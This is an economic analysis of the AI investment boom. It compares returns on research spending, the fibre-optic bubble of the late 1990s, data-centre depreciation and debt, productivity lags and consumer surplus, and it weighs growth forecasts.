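The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Moretti and colleagues mainly measure what companies spend on research a year later. Fieldhouse and Mertens find something similar. An extra dollar of defence research capital came with up to 85 cents of private research capital after about five years, but this later reversed. The productivity gain that Moretti and colleagues report is probably too small to show up in national data.

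Antolin-Diaz and Surico include both world wars in their data, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens begin in 1948, after the wartime contracts that Gross and Sampat found so fruitful. Antolin-Diaz and Surico also combine military and civilian research in one category. In the data of Fieldhouse and Mertens, each extra dollar of defence research capital came with up to 93 cents of additional civilian research capital, so a military build-up may raise productivity largely through the civilian research that Congress funds at the same time.

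### How much of AI spending is research?

Applying these returns to AI requires knowing how much of the spending pays for research. American statisticians count work as R&D if it adds to knowledge or uses knowledge to design something new. Experiments with new ways of training a model clearly qualify. The final training run of a model that a company is about to sell is closer to product development. A server used to answer customers' questions is ordinary capital equipment.

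Company accounts give only a rough idea of how AI spending divides between research and capital. In 2024 Alphabet reported about $49 billion of R&D and $53 billion of capital spending, and Meta about $44 billion and $39 billion. The R&D figures cover far more than AI, including advertising systems and, at Meta, virtual-reality headsets. They also include depreciation on research servers that the companies had already counted as capital spending, so adding the two figures would count some spending twice. Both companies' capital budgets for 2026 are more than three and a half times their 2024 capital spending. Unless their research expenses grew as fast, the mix has shifted towards buildings and chips.

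The accounts of a company that does little except AI would be more useful. Epoch AI independently estimated that OpenAI, one such company, spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. Final training runs of released models took less than half of the $5 billion, so research made up about 70% of the total if those runs count as research, and between 35% and 70% if they don't. The share must be much lower at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, because their servers also handle online shopping, office software and other companies' data, but none of them publishes how it divides its computing.

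The table shows how the net social return per year on a mixed dollar depends on the share spent on research. The calculation assumes that ordinary capital earns 7%, the average American return that Fieldhouse and Mertens use. Research earns either the 55% that Bloom and colleagues found for private companies or the 171% for civilian public research, both less 16% for knowledge going out of date.

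| Share of spending that is research | Return if AI research is like private research | Return if it is like civilian public research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% |
| 25% | 15% | 44% |
| 50% | 23% | 81% |
| 70% | 29% | 111% |

The right-hand column is very unlikely to apply to AI spending. The leading AI companies keep most of their methods secret and spend heavily on developing products, and Fieldhouse and Mertens blame these two features for the poor returns on defence research. AI isn't as closed as missile design, since rivals copy a good deal of it within months and the companies sell the results to the public. The 55% return on private research seems a fairer starting point, but it could easily be too high.

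One reason is that AI research may go out of date faster. If it loses half its value each year instead of 16%, the net return falls from 39% to 5%, which is less than ordinary capital earns. A higher research share would then slightly lower the overall return. A model's trained parameters probably lose value that fast, but knowledge of how to train models lasts longer, so the net return should be somewhere between 5% and 39%.

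The return also depends on how much is spent. In the formula above, it equals the elasticity divided by the stock of research capital as a share of GDP, so it falls as the stock grows. If the government's stock rose from 6% of GDP to 8.2% and the elasticity stayed the same, the return would fall from 183% to 134%. The extra 2.2% of GDP is what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending in 2026 alone. Only part of that is research, but it would still be a very fast increase for one field.

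Public research spending also buys different things from AI spending. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper by Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), estimates that 54% of federal spending on civilian research pays for people, including students and young scientists who later work elsewhere. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, when a budget increase was big enough to raise the government's research capital by 1%, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose by more than 1% about ten years later. Buying chips doesn't train anyone, although it may make the researchers who use them more productive.

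The public figure is also an average over thousands of projects in medicine, physics, energy and space, where a few great successes can make up for the rest. Most of today's AI money goes into one family of technologies, so even if AI's expected return matched that average, the actual return could be far above or below it.

The 55% includes what the investing company earns, which isn't a spillover. Typical estimates put that private return at 20–30%, leaving about 30% for everyone else. If research made up 10% of the four companies' planned spending of about $730 billion, it would produce spillovers of about $22 billion a year. If it made up 70%, they would be about $150 billion a year. Both figures are before allowing for knowledge going out of date. They exclude what users gain from cheap or free AI services, which could be worth more. They also exclude the return on the rest of the spending,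 which earns its 7% only if enough customers use the data centres.

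## Overbuilding: what remains when investors lose

If too few customers use the data centres, investors lose money, but the buildings and equipment remain and somebody else can buy them cheaply. People who expect an AI crash to do some good usually point to the fibre-optic cable that American companies laid in the late 1990s. Most of those companies went bankrupt, and some of the cable later carried internet traffic. But the loss was large, and much of what AI companies buy won't last as long as cable.

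### From bankruptcy to cheap bandwidth

Overbuilding often starts when several companies each expect to win a large share of a new market and build accordingly. Sending more data through a cable already in the ground costs almost nothing, so a company with spare capacity would rather cut its price than sell nothing. Its rivals do the same until none of them earns enough to repay its debts, and the creditors sell the cable for whatever they can get.

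The Canadian company 360networks spent $850 million on a cable across the Atlantic, which later sold for $18 million. It cost about $10 million a year to run. To earn a 10% return, an owner who had paid $850 million would have needed $95 million a year from customers, while one who had paid $18 million would have needed less than $12 million. The cable could carry 192 gigabits a second when all internet traffic across the Atlantic averaged about 70.

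Much of the benefit from overbuilding is a transfer from investors to customers. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a cable and sells it for $10 million, the new owner breaks even, and customers gain $60 million more than they pay. The first investors have lost $90 million, so society is $30 million worse off. Society benefits overall only if customers gain more than $90 million. If somebody would have laid the same cable five years later anyway, only the gains from those five years count.

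Bankruptcies alone don't show that companies built too much. *Subsea cable investment* (2025), an economics paper, describes two opposing effects. A new cable takes business from rivals, which encourages companies to build too much. But it can also increase demand elsewhere on the network, where the builder earns nothing, which encourages companies to build too little.

### The fibre boom of 1996 to 2001

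Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, just as the internet was becoming a business. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) blame the boom on this mixture of new rules and new technology, which made demand very hard to forecast. The most damaging claim came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, which said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, Dreazen reported that analysts later put growth closer to 100% a year. Over three years, traffic grows about 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days, but only eightfold if it doubles every year.

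Better equipment made the glut much worse. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the amount of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold, and new equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

Estimates of telecoms spending during the bubble depend on what they include. *Dark Fiber, Again*, from the newsletter divergentcompute, gives a common figure of more than $500 billion for 1996 to 2001, most of it borrowed, but this also covers switches and wireless networks. Andrew Odlyzko's *Technology manias* (2008) puts the bubble itself at about $150 billion, or 1.5% of a year's GDP, including about $100 billion for long-distance fibre. The full $150 billion was a smaller share of GDP than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending in 2026 alone.

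Figures for the share of fibre in use range from about 1% to 11%, mostly because some count strands and others count capacity. A strand can carry many channels of light at once, and a company switches on only the ones it needs. According to Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery*, about 10% of strands carried traffic, and only about 10% of the channels on those were in use, so companies were using about 1% of the total capacity. Wired reported a similar share of strands, about 11%, on routes between cities.

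The most quoted figure, that 2.7% of installed fibre was in use, comes from the research firm TeleGeography and was reported in Dreazen's article. A Merrill Lynch study estimated that 3% of active capacity was used in 2001, and the bank's next estimate, for 2002, was 10.7%. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reports that the fibre maker OFS thought such numbers too gloomy, partly because an average hides the busy hours. OFS had fibre to sell, but it was right about the busy hours.

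Dreazen reports that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two years, or 88% in total. TeleGeography's Beckert (2002), in *Bandwidth price collapse*, found that prices fell by more than 90% over two to three years on most routes, and that some wholesale capacity sold for 99% less than when its owners built their networks. Beckert expected some bankrupt companies to return with networks that had cost their new owners a tenth of the price of building one. Rivals still repaying their loans could not match these companies' prices.

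*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) counts 19 national networks in 2001 and says almost all the companies were bankrupt in 2002. This is an overstatement, because AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 never filed for bankruptcy. But WorldCom, Global Crossing, Williams, 360networks and XO did, and Dreazen's "most" seems right for the long-distance carriers.

Hogendorn also found that many of the 19 networks had little separate cable. Companies leased or swapped strands in one another's conduits, the buried pipes that hold the fibre, and these deals accounted for more than half of the growth in mileage. Measured by the routes companies owned, the industry was about as competitive as one with eight firms of equal size. Hogendorn concluded that the swaps were excessive but the physical building was not.

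Odlyzko, by contrast, calls the $100 billion of long-distance fibre a waste, apart from some indirect benefits. Hogendorn counts miles of route, and one route can hold hundreds of strands, so rivals may have dug a sensible number of trenches between cities but put far too much fibre in them. Within cities, they also dug too many trenches. Charles Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes companies laying fibre next to cable that others had buried a month earlier, until the mayor of Washington suspended the digging.

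### Did the spare fibre help?

Companies bought some of the leftover fibre. Level 3 took over WilTel, the successor to the Williams network, at the end of 2005, and Google was planning to use unlit fibre, according to *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006). This shows only that the fibre had some value. There seems to be no careful measurement of how much later services owed to it, including Netflix and Zoom, which it carried according to the popular story told in TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*.

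Network engineers disagree about how much of the fibre was ever used. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, an online discussion, Odlyzko's impression was that much of the fibre from around 2000 was never lit because better fibre came on the market. Companies did later use some of the empty conduits, since carriers had often buried four and filled only one. Another engineer replied that most of the old fibre was a standard type that should still work. Neither had data, and Odlyzko asked the others for some.

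Online video was held back by connections to homes rather than by long-distance capacity. Streaming services had to wait for telephone and cable companies to make a separate, expensive investment in those connections, and broadband reached half of American households in 2007, according to Greenstein (2021) in *Digital Infrastructure*.

A rough calculation suggests that a much smaller boom would have done nearly as well. If companies were using 2.7% of the fibre in 2002 and traffic grew by 40% a year, the network would have taken almost 11 years to fill up. A third as much fibre would have been enough until about 2010, even if equipment had stopped improving. The spare capacity probably helped newcomers by keeping prices low, but several competing networks with modern equipment could have done this without such a glut. So the internet's later success doesn't justify the last tens of billions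 of dollars of investment.

The losses from the crash went beyond the money spent on fibre. Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate in July 2002 that by some estimates the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion in market value. Lucent, which owned Bell Laboratories, one of the country's great research centres, had lent customers money to buy its equipment. When those customers failed, Lucent laid off tens of thousands of people and Bell Laboratories shrank.

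Other manias turned out better for the public. Odlyzko estimates that the dot-com companies invested only $10–20 billion and that Yahoo alone was worth more than all the failures cost. British investors lost about a third of what they put into railways in the 1840s, but society lost less because people used the lines.

### What would be left of an AI data centre

Buildings, grid connections and power plants last for decades, and a new owner could use them for other kinds of computing or for industry. A plant on the public grid can supply other customers, but one that serves a single remote site may have none. Utilities often spread the cost of new lines over all their customers, so households could end up paying for a data centre that closes. In 2025 Ohio's regulator reduced this risk by making large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they had asked for, even if they use less.

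Most of the money goes into things that wear out or go out of date much sooner. Early in 2026 Alphabet said about 60% of its capital spending went on servers, and Microsoft said about two thirds of its spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly chips. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over up to six years in their accounts, and Meta spreads it over five and a half. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI.

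A chip can lose its economic value while it still works. Suppose an old chip does one unit of work a year and uses $1,000 of electricity and cooling. A new one costs $40,000, lasts five years, and does five units a year for $2,000 of electricity. Each unit from the new chip costs $2,000 in total, of which $400 is electricity. While companies are still buying new chips, the price of a unit has to be around $2,000, so the old chip earns $1,000 a year above its running costs. In a glut, owners of new chips will accept anything above $400, and if the price falls below $1,000, the old chip isn't worth running.

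In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips stay useful for only two to three years, and that the big companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The main evidence against this is that customers still rent old chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said that same month that a batch of Nvidia's 2022 model had come off contract and been rented again at 95% of the original price. But that was during a shortage, when old chips would be expected to rent well. Memory has since become scarce and expensive, which probably also keeps old chips in use.

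Fibre-optic cables already in the ground became more useful as the equipment at their ends improved. In AI, much of the progress is in the chips themselves, so each new generation makes the installed ones less valuable. Better software helps old chips by letting them run a better model each year, but they have to compete with new chips running the same model.

The table estimates how much of $100 of spending is still useful after ten years. Only the 60% for AI equipment comes from company statements. The other shares are assumptions, and one of these is that a new owner must replace all the electronics within ten years.

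| What the money bought | Cost | Still useful after ten years | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre: routes, trenches and conduits | $50 | 90% | $45 |
| Fibre: the cable itself | $20 | 50% | $10 |
| Fibre: lasers and switches | $30 | 0% | $0 |
| **Fibre network, total** | **$100** | | **$55** |
| AI: land and buildings | $10 | 90% | $9 |
| AI: grid connection, power and cooling | $30 | 60% | $18 |
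| AI: chips and other computing equipment | $60 | 0% | $0 |
| **AI data centre, total** | **$100** | | **$27** |

If a tenth of the chips' value survived, the AI total would rise to $33 per $100 spent. If nobody ever used half of the fibre routes, the fibre total would fall to about $27, the same as for AI. The value left also depends on how much was invested. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have spent $1.3 trillion since 2023. Not all of it went into AI data centres, but if it had, 27% would be about $350 billion. On the same assumptions, Odlyzko's figure of $100 billion for fibre gives $55 billion, or about $100 billion in today's money.

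The timing of a crash matters more for AI than it did for fibre. A cable can still carry traffic after five idle years, but a chip loses most of its useful life in that time. Someone who bought a failed data centre two years after it opened would get a lot of cheap computing, provided customers came quickly.

### What a model is worth after its maker fails

A trained model is a file, so it doesn't wear out, and any number of people could use copies of it at once. If a failed company's creditors published its best model, the public could use it for little more than the cost of the chips needed to run it. But creditors want the highest price, which would probably come from a rival that wanted to keep the model secret.

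A failed AI company's closed model might not sell for much, because open-weight models are only some months behind and it would soon have free competitors if nobody improved it. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection in March 2024, it reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license the company's models. Investors had put in about $1.5 billion. Microsoft seems to have mainly wanted the staff. Open-weight models that a company released before it failed would stay available, though nobody would be responsible for updating them.

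### Debt, cash and the warnings of late 2026

In December 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. Companies would raise about half of this externally, mostly as debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

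The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Some of it is circular because chip makers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on chips and cloud services. It is opaque because separate legal entities often borrow the money, while the cloud companies promise to rent the building or guarantee the loan. Trouble at one company could therefore spread to lenders who don't know how exposed they are. The Bank also thinks AI borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world, which would crowd out other investment.

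Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026, though prices later partly recovered. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that the main index of chip makers' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Bank found that the damage to other markets had been limited, but warned that a bigger shock could force investors to sell government bonds too. A lasting fall in share prices would also end the boost that the stock boom has given to American GDP.

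Defenders of the spending reply that the companies behind it are much stronger than the fibre carriers were, because the carriers mostly borrowed. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta earn large profits from other businesses, and their operations brought in about $550 billion in cash in their 2025 financial years. That is a good answer to fears of bankruptcy but a weaker one to the warnings about debt, because their capital budgets for 2026 are about a third larger than that. Unless their cash flow has grown as much, they will have to borrow or use savings.

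They also say the demand is real. Carriers lit only a small part of their fibre, while AI companies complain that they can't get enough chips. *Dark Fiber, Again* describes a large cloud company whose shares rose 9% after it announced in 2026 that it would sell its excess AI computing. That could be an early sign of a glut or a sign that others were eager to buy. Contracts can also make demand look broader than it is. At the end of 2025 Microsoft had $625 billion of signed orders from business customers, about 45% of it from OpenAI, which was losing money and would need to raise money from new investors to pay.

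If the defenders are right about the companies' finances, a glut would also be less likely to produce cheap assets for newcomers. Fibre became cheap partly because bankrupt owners had to sell. A company with Alphabet's profits can leave a half-built site empty or use its spare chips itself. Forced sales are more likely among the smaller firms that borrowed to build data centres and rent them out, but the cloud companies, with their large cash flows, would be well placed to buy those assets.

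## How long gains take to arrive, and who receives them

Whether the data centres fill up depends a good deal on how soon other businesses learn to use AI well. Past general-purpose technologies took decades to raise national productivity because companies had to reorganise their work around them, which was slow and expensive.

### Electric motors and the factory floor

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in a 1990 paper. A nineteenth-century factory typically had one steam engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. The whole shaft had to turn even when only a few machines were running. Owners built factories several floors high to keep the shafts short.

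Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machines, and they took about twenty more years to reach half. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but brought few other gains. The large gains came when owners put a small motor on each machine. They could then build cheaper single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest. The economist Paul David estimated that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing's total factor productivity growth in the 1920s.

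The delay was often sensible. An owner with a sound steam-driven factory had no reason to knock it down, so the new layouts spread mostly as old buildings wore out. Architects and engineers could also learn to design such factories only by building some.

### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians record a firm's computer purchases as investment, but when its managers spend a year redesigning procedures and retraining staff, they mostly record the wages without any matching output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in a 2021 paper that, as a result, measured productivity dips or stagnates while firms reorganise and then climbs steeply. They call this path the productivity J-curve.

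Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit a year. For two years it moves ten of them from production to redesigning the work around a new technology. Each year of redesign lets the firm make five more units in every later year.

| Year | Units made | Redesign work, in units forgone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 10 | 105 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
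| 4 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

Official figures would show output per worker falling by 10% in year 1 and rising by 16% in year 3. If statisticians counted the redesign as investment, output per worker would never fall, and it would rise by only 5% in year 3. The official figures therefore understate progress at first and overstate it later. The firm doesn't recover its 15 lost units until year 4.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investment in software and computer hardware would have made American total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official level by 2017. They inferred the size of the unrecorded investment from share prices, so the estimate's accuracy depends on investors' judgement.

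The J-curve theory is also too easy to use as an excuse, because it predicts weak productivity figures in the early years of a great technology, and a mediocre technology would produce the same figures. A better test is whether firms that spend more on reorganising gain more. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research, describes a study of over 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. AI raised their output per worker by 4% on average, and each extra percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 points to the gain. That fits the J-curve, though well-run firms may simply do more training and also gain more from AI.

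### From the first chips to the boom of 1995–2004

Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 1974 and 1994, then by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. This faster growth began about 36 years after the first chips and 24 years after Intel's first microprocessor.

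The internet's lag is harder to date. The National Science Foundation finished handing over to commercial carriers in 1995, just as the boom began. Few businesses were doing much online at the time. The early gains came largely from chip and computer makers, whose products were improving very quickly, and from other companies buying those products. Retailers, wholesalers and financial firms contributed more after 2000. The internet probably helped them, but they had already been installing computers for decades.

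The productivity boom faded around 2004, and growth averaged only 1.3% a year over the next decade. The slowdown seems more likely to have happened because companies had finished the most profitable reorganisation than because statistics missed the value of free online services. Syverson found in 2017 that the slowdown was much too large for the missing value to explain. Without it, American GDP in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, far more than any reasonable estimate of what free services were worth.

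The gains did not disappear. Ten years of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher, which matches the estimate for information technology that the White House economists cite. A general-purpose technology raises the level of productivity, and growth is faster only while the economy moves to the new level. Baily, Byrne and colleagues make this point about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). They expect it to raise productivity, but its effect on growth depends on how quickly firms adopt it, and firms have been slow to adopt such technologies in the past.

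If AI took as long as the integrated circuit to produce a boom, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the boom would begin around 2058. That seems much too late, because AI runs on computers and phones that people already own. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, faster adoption than that of personal computers or the internet at comparable stages. Even a ten-year lag would be a problem for today's investors, because most of the chips they are buying will be worth little by the early 2030s. The gains would go to whoever owned the next generation of chips.

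### How much innovators keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept about 2% of the total value of their innovations since 1948. In his model, they capture about 7% of the gain at first, and that share then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy them and prices fall.

Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society for ever. The inventor keeps $7 of that in the first year, and the amount falls by 20% a year. At a discount rate of 7%, the inventor's profits are worth about $28 today and the total benefit about $1,530, so the inventor's share is 1.8%.

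Nordhaus's 2% figure can be reconciled with the 20–30% that companies typically earn on their research, which is around half of the social return. He counted only profits above the ordinary return on investment, and compared them with all the gains from technical progress, including improvements that no company had paid to research. An innovator who keeps 2% by this measure can still have earned a decent return.

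AI companies might keep little of the value they create. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that business customers can switch models by editing a setting, whereas someone who leaves Facebook loses contact with friends. Cheap open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge. They compare MiniMax's M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. The leaders must also keep spending on new models, and the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its revenue on staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

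Some of the same facts could help the leaders. Few rivals can afford a cost that multiplies by 2.4 each year. A company whose model improves through use could pull ahead, as Google did in search, though business customers usually forbid AI companies to train on their data. Software that draws on a customer's files, accounts and habits is also harder to replace than a chatbot. The price gap above could also be a sign of the leaders' strength, because many customers are evidently willing to pay about twenty times more for the better model.

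Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect chip makers to keep much of the gain for now, because AI companies can't easily switch suppliers. In the long run, they expect much of it to go to firms that reorganise their work around AI, as it did to factory owners who rebuilt their plants around electric motors. Buying the technology isn't enough. From 2009 the American government spent $27 billion on moving hospital records to computers, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day on those records.

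### What chatbots are worth to their users

Most people pay nothing for AI chatbots, so GDP records little of their value. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured the consumer surplus in *What is Generative AI Worth?* by asking American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

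| Survey | Average value a month | Median value a month | Users | Consumer surplus a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a third survey, in July 2026, put the total at $183 billion. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the whole increase came from new users.

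The average is more than ten times the median, which means that a minority of enthusiasts account for most of the total. Multiplying the median by the number of users would give only about $16 billion. The average is still the right figure for a national total, because the enthusiasts' gains are real gains. The trouble is that the survey measures them badly. The study fits a logistic curve to the answers, and the published average and median for March 2026 imply roughly this one:

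share of users who refuse $p a month = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ 11.48)^0.41)

On this curve, 29% of users would refuse $100 and about 18% would refuse $500. The survey offered nobody more than $500, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues stop counting there. Stopping at $100 would give a total of about $53 billion, and continuing to $1,000 would give about $280 billion. They regard the $500 limit as cautious, but only 12% of respondents actually refused $500, so the curve may overstate how many users would refuse the highest offers.

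People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 cites a review that found an average ratio of about seven to one, which would reduce the $172 billion to about $25 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the higher figure is the correct measure for something people already have. The blogger also asks why so few ChatGPT users pay $20 a month for something supposedly worth $124.50 to them. That objection is weaker, because the typical user values it at about $11 and can use a free version.

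Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with the $14.2 billion that four leading AI companies were expected to earn from consumers worldwide in 2025, and find the result consistent with Nordhaus. But Nordhaus measured profits, not revenue. The companies' revenue is about 8% of the combined value of revenue and consumer gains if consumers gain $172 billion, and nearly half if they gain $16 billion. The figures still suggest that many users get far more than they pay for. Even $183 billion a year is only a quarter of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are investing in 2026, so the case for the spending depends largely on businesses.

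### Why businesses report small gains

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Large firms use it more than small ones. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Imas summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which larger companies also dominate. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% said it had not affected their employment or productivity in the past three years.

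Effects on profit are also limited. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Using revenue data, Baslandze and colleagues found that in 2025 AI added about 0.8% to revenue per worker in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Executives at the companies thought the gains were larger.

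Effects are much bigger in experiments on particular tasks. Customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14–15% more problems an hour, and almost 5,000 software developers in three trials completed 26% more pieces of work. The bank Goldman Sachs likewise found gains of about 30% in two uses of AI but no meaningful link to productivity across the economy, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*.

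Most of the gap between gains on a task and gains for a firm comes from averaging over work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed of that part. The same work now takes 85% of the time, so the developer can do about 18% more, provided that colleagues can review the extra code. If a tenth of the firm's staff are developers and the others gain nothing, the firm's output rises by less than 2%. A study of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark found no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT came out, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Those workers used much weaker models than today's, but stronger models won't shorten the other 70% of the developer's week unless the firm reorganises that work too.

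### The dispute over American productivity

American output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.4% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). One quarter's growth is weak evidence of a trend, though, and the bureau first estimated the third-quarter rate at 3.6%.

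Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that an AI take-off had become visible. Furman, after years of doubt, agreed in March that the data might be showing some effect. But in July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI had added perhaps 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. The extra growth since then has raised output per hour by about 5%, so by his estimate AI accounts for only about a tenth of it. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

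*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) divides American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity is growing faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, than in the others. But that was already true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. A widening gap would be better evidence of an AI effect than any national figure.

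Output per hour also rises when companies give workers more equipment, so it overstates spillovers. Before the strong third quarter, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that growth in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, which was falling in the 2026 data then available. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the agency that compiles American GDP, found in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the result weakened under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

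Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes a $400 bet on productivity growth between Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, an economist known for pessimism about new technology. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour grows by more than 1.8% a year on average over the 2020s. Given growth so far, Gordon would win only if it averaged less than about 0.8% a year from now until the end of 2029. Since most of the growth so far seems to have causes other than AI, Brynjolfsson could win even if he is wrong about AI.

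### What the growth forecasts assume

Several well-known forecasts use nearly the same formula:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's work that AI could affect × share of that work where using AI pays × cost saving × labour's share of costs

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs to five forecasts side by side. Two date from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The other three are scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published.

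| Forecast | Work affected | Where AI pays | Cost saving | Labour share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.7% over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% over ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% over six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% over six years |
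| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% over six years |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale, so multiplying the percentages in each row of their table gives less than the published gain. The gap is largest in the extreme scenario, where the product is about 9.9% and the published gain is 13.4%.

The first two forecasts differ tenfold, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. Acemoglu's inputs come from studies of early models, and his 20% and 23% figures now look too low. Soto and colleagues note that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. But the share of work where AI can be used profitably depends on reorganisation as well as on the models, and the evidence from firms on reorganisation is much less encouraging.

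GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because higher productivity attracts more investment. Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the middle scenario.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, instead ask how productive AI must become for the companies' spending to make sense. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. If AI productivity then rises by a factor x, companies want x times as much capital, and over 2024–27 they must pay for the expansion and for four years of wear:

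620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × x) = 2,452

The right-hand side is actual and expected spending in billions of dollars, and the solution is x ≈ 2.7. This one jump raises GDP by only about 5% by 2030 because the AI sector is small. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another such jump in each of two years. One more jump would bring the gain to about 20%, and two more would bring it to 58%.

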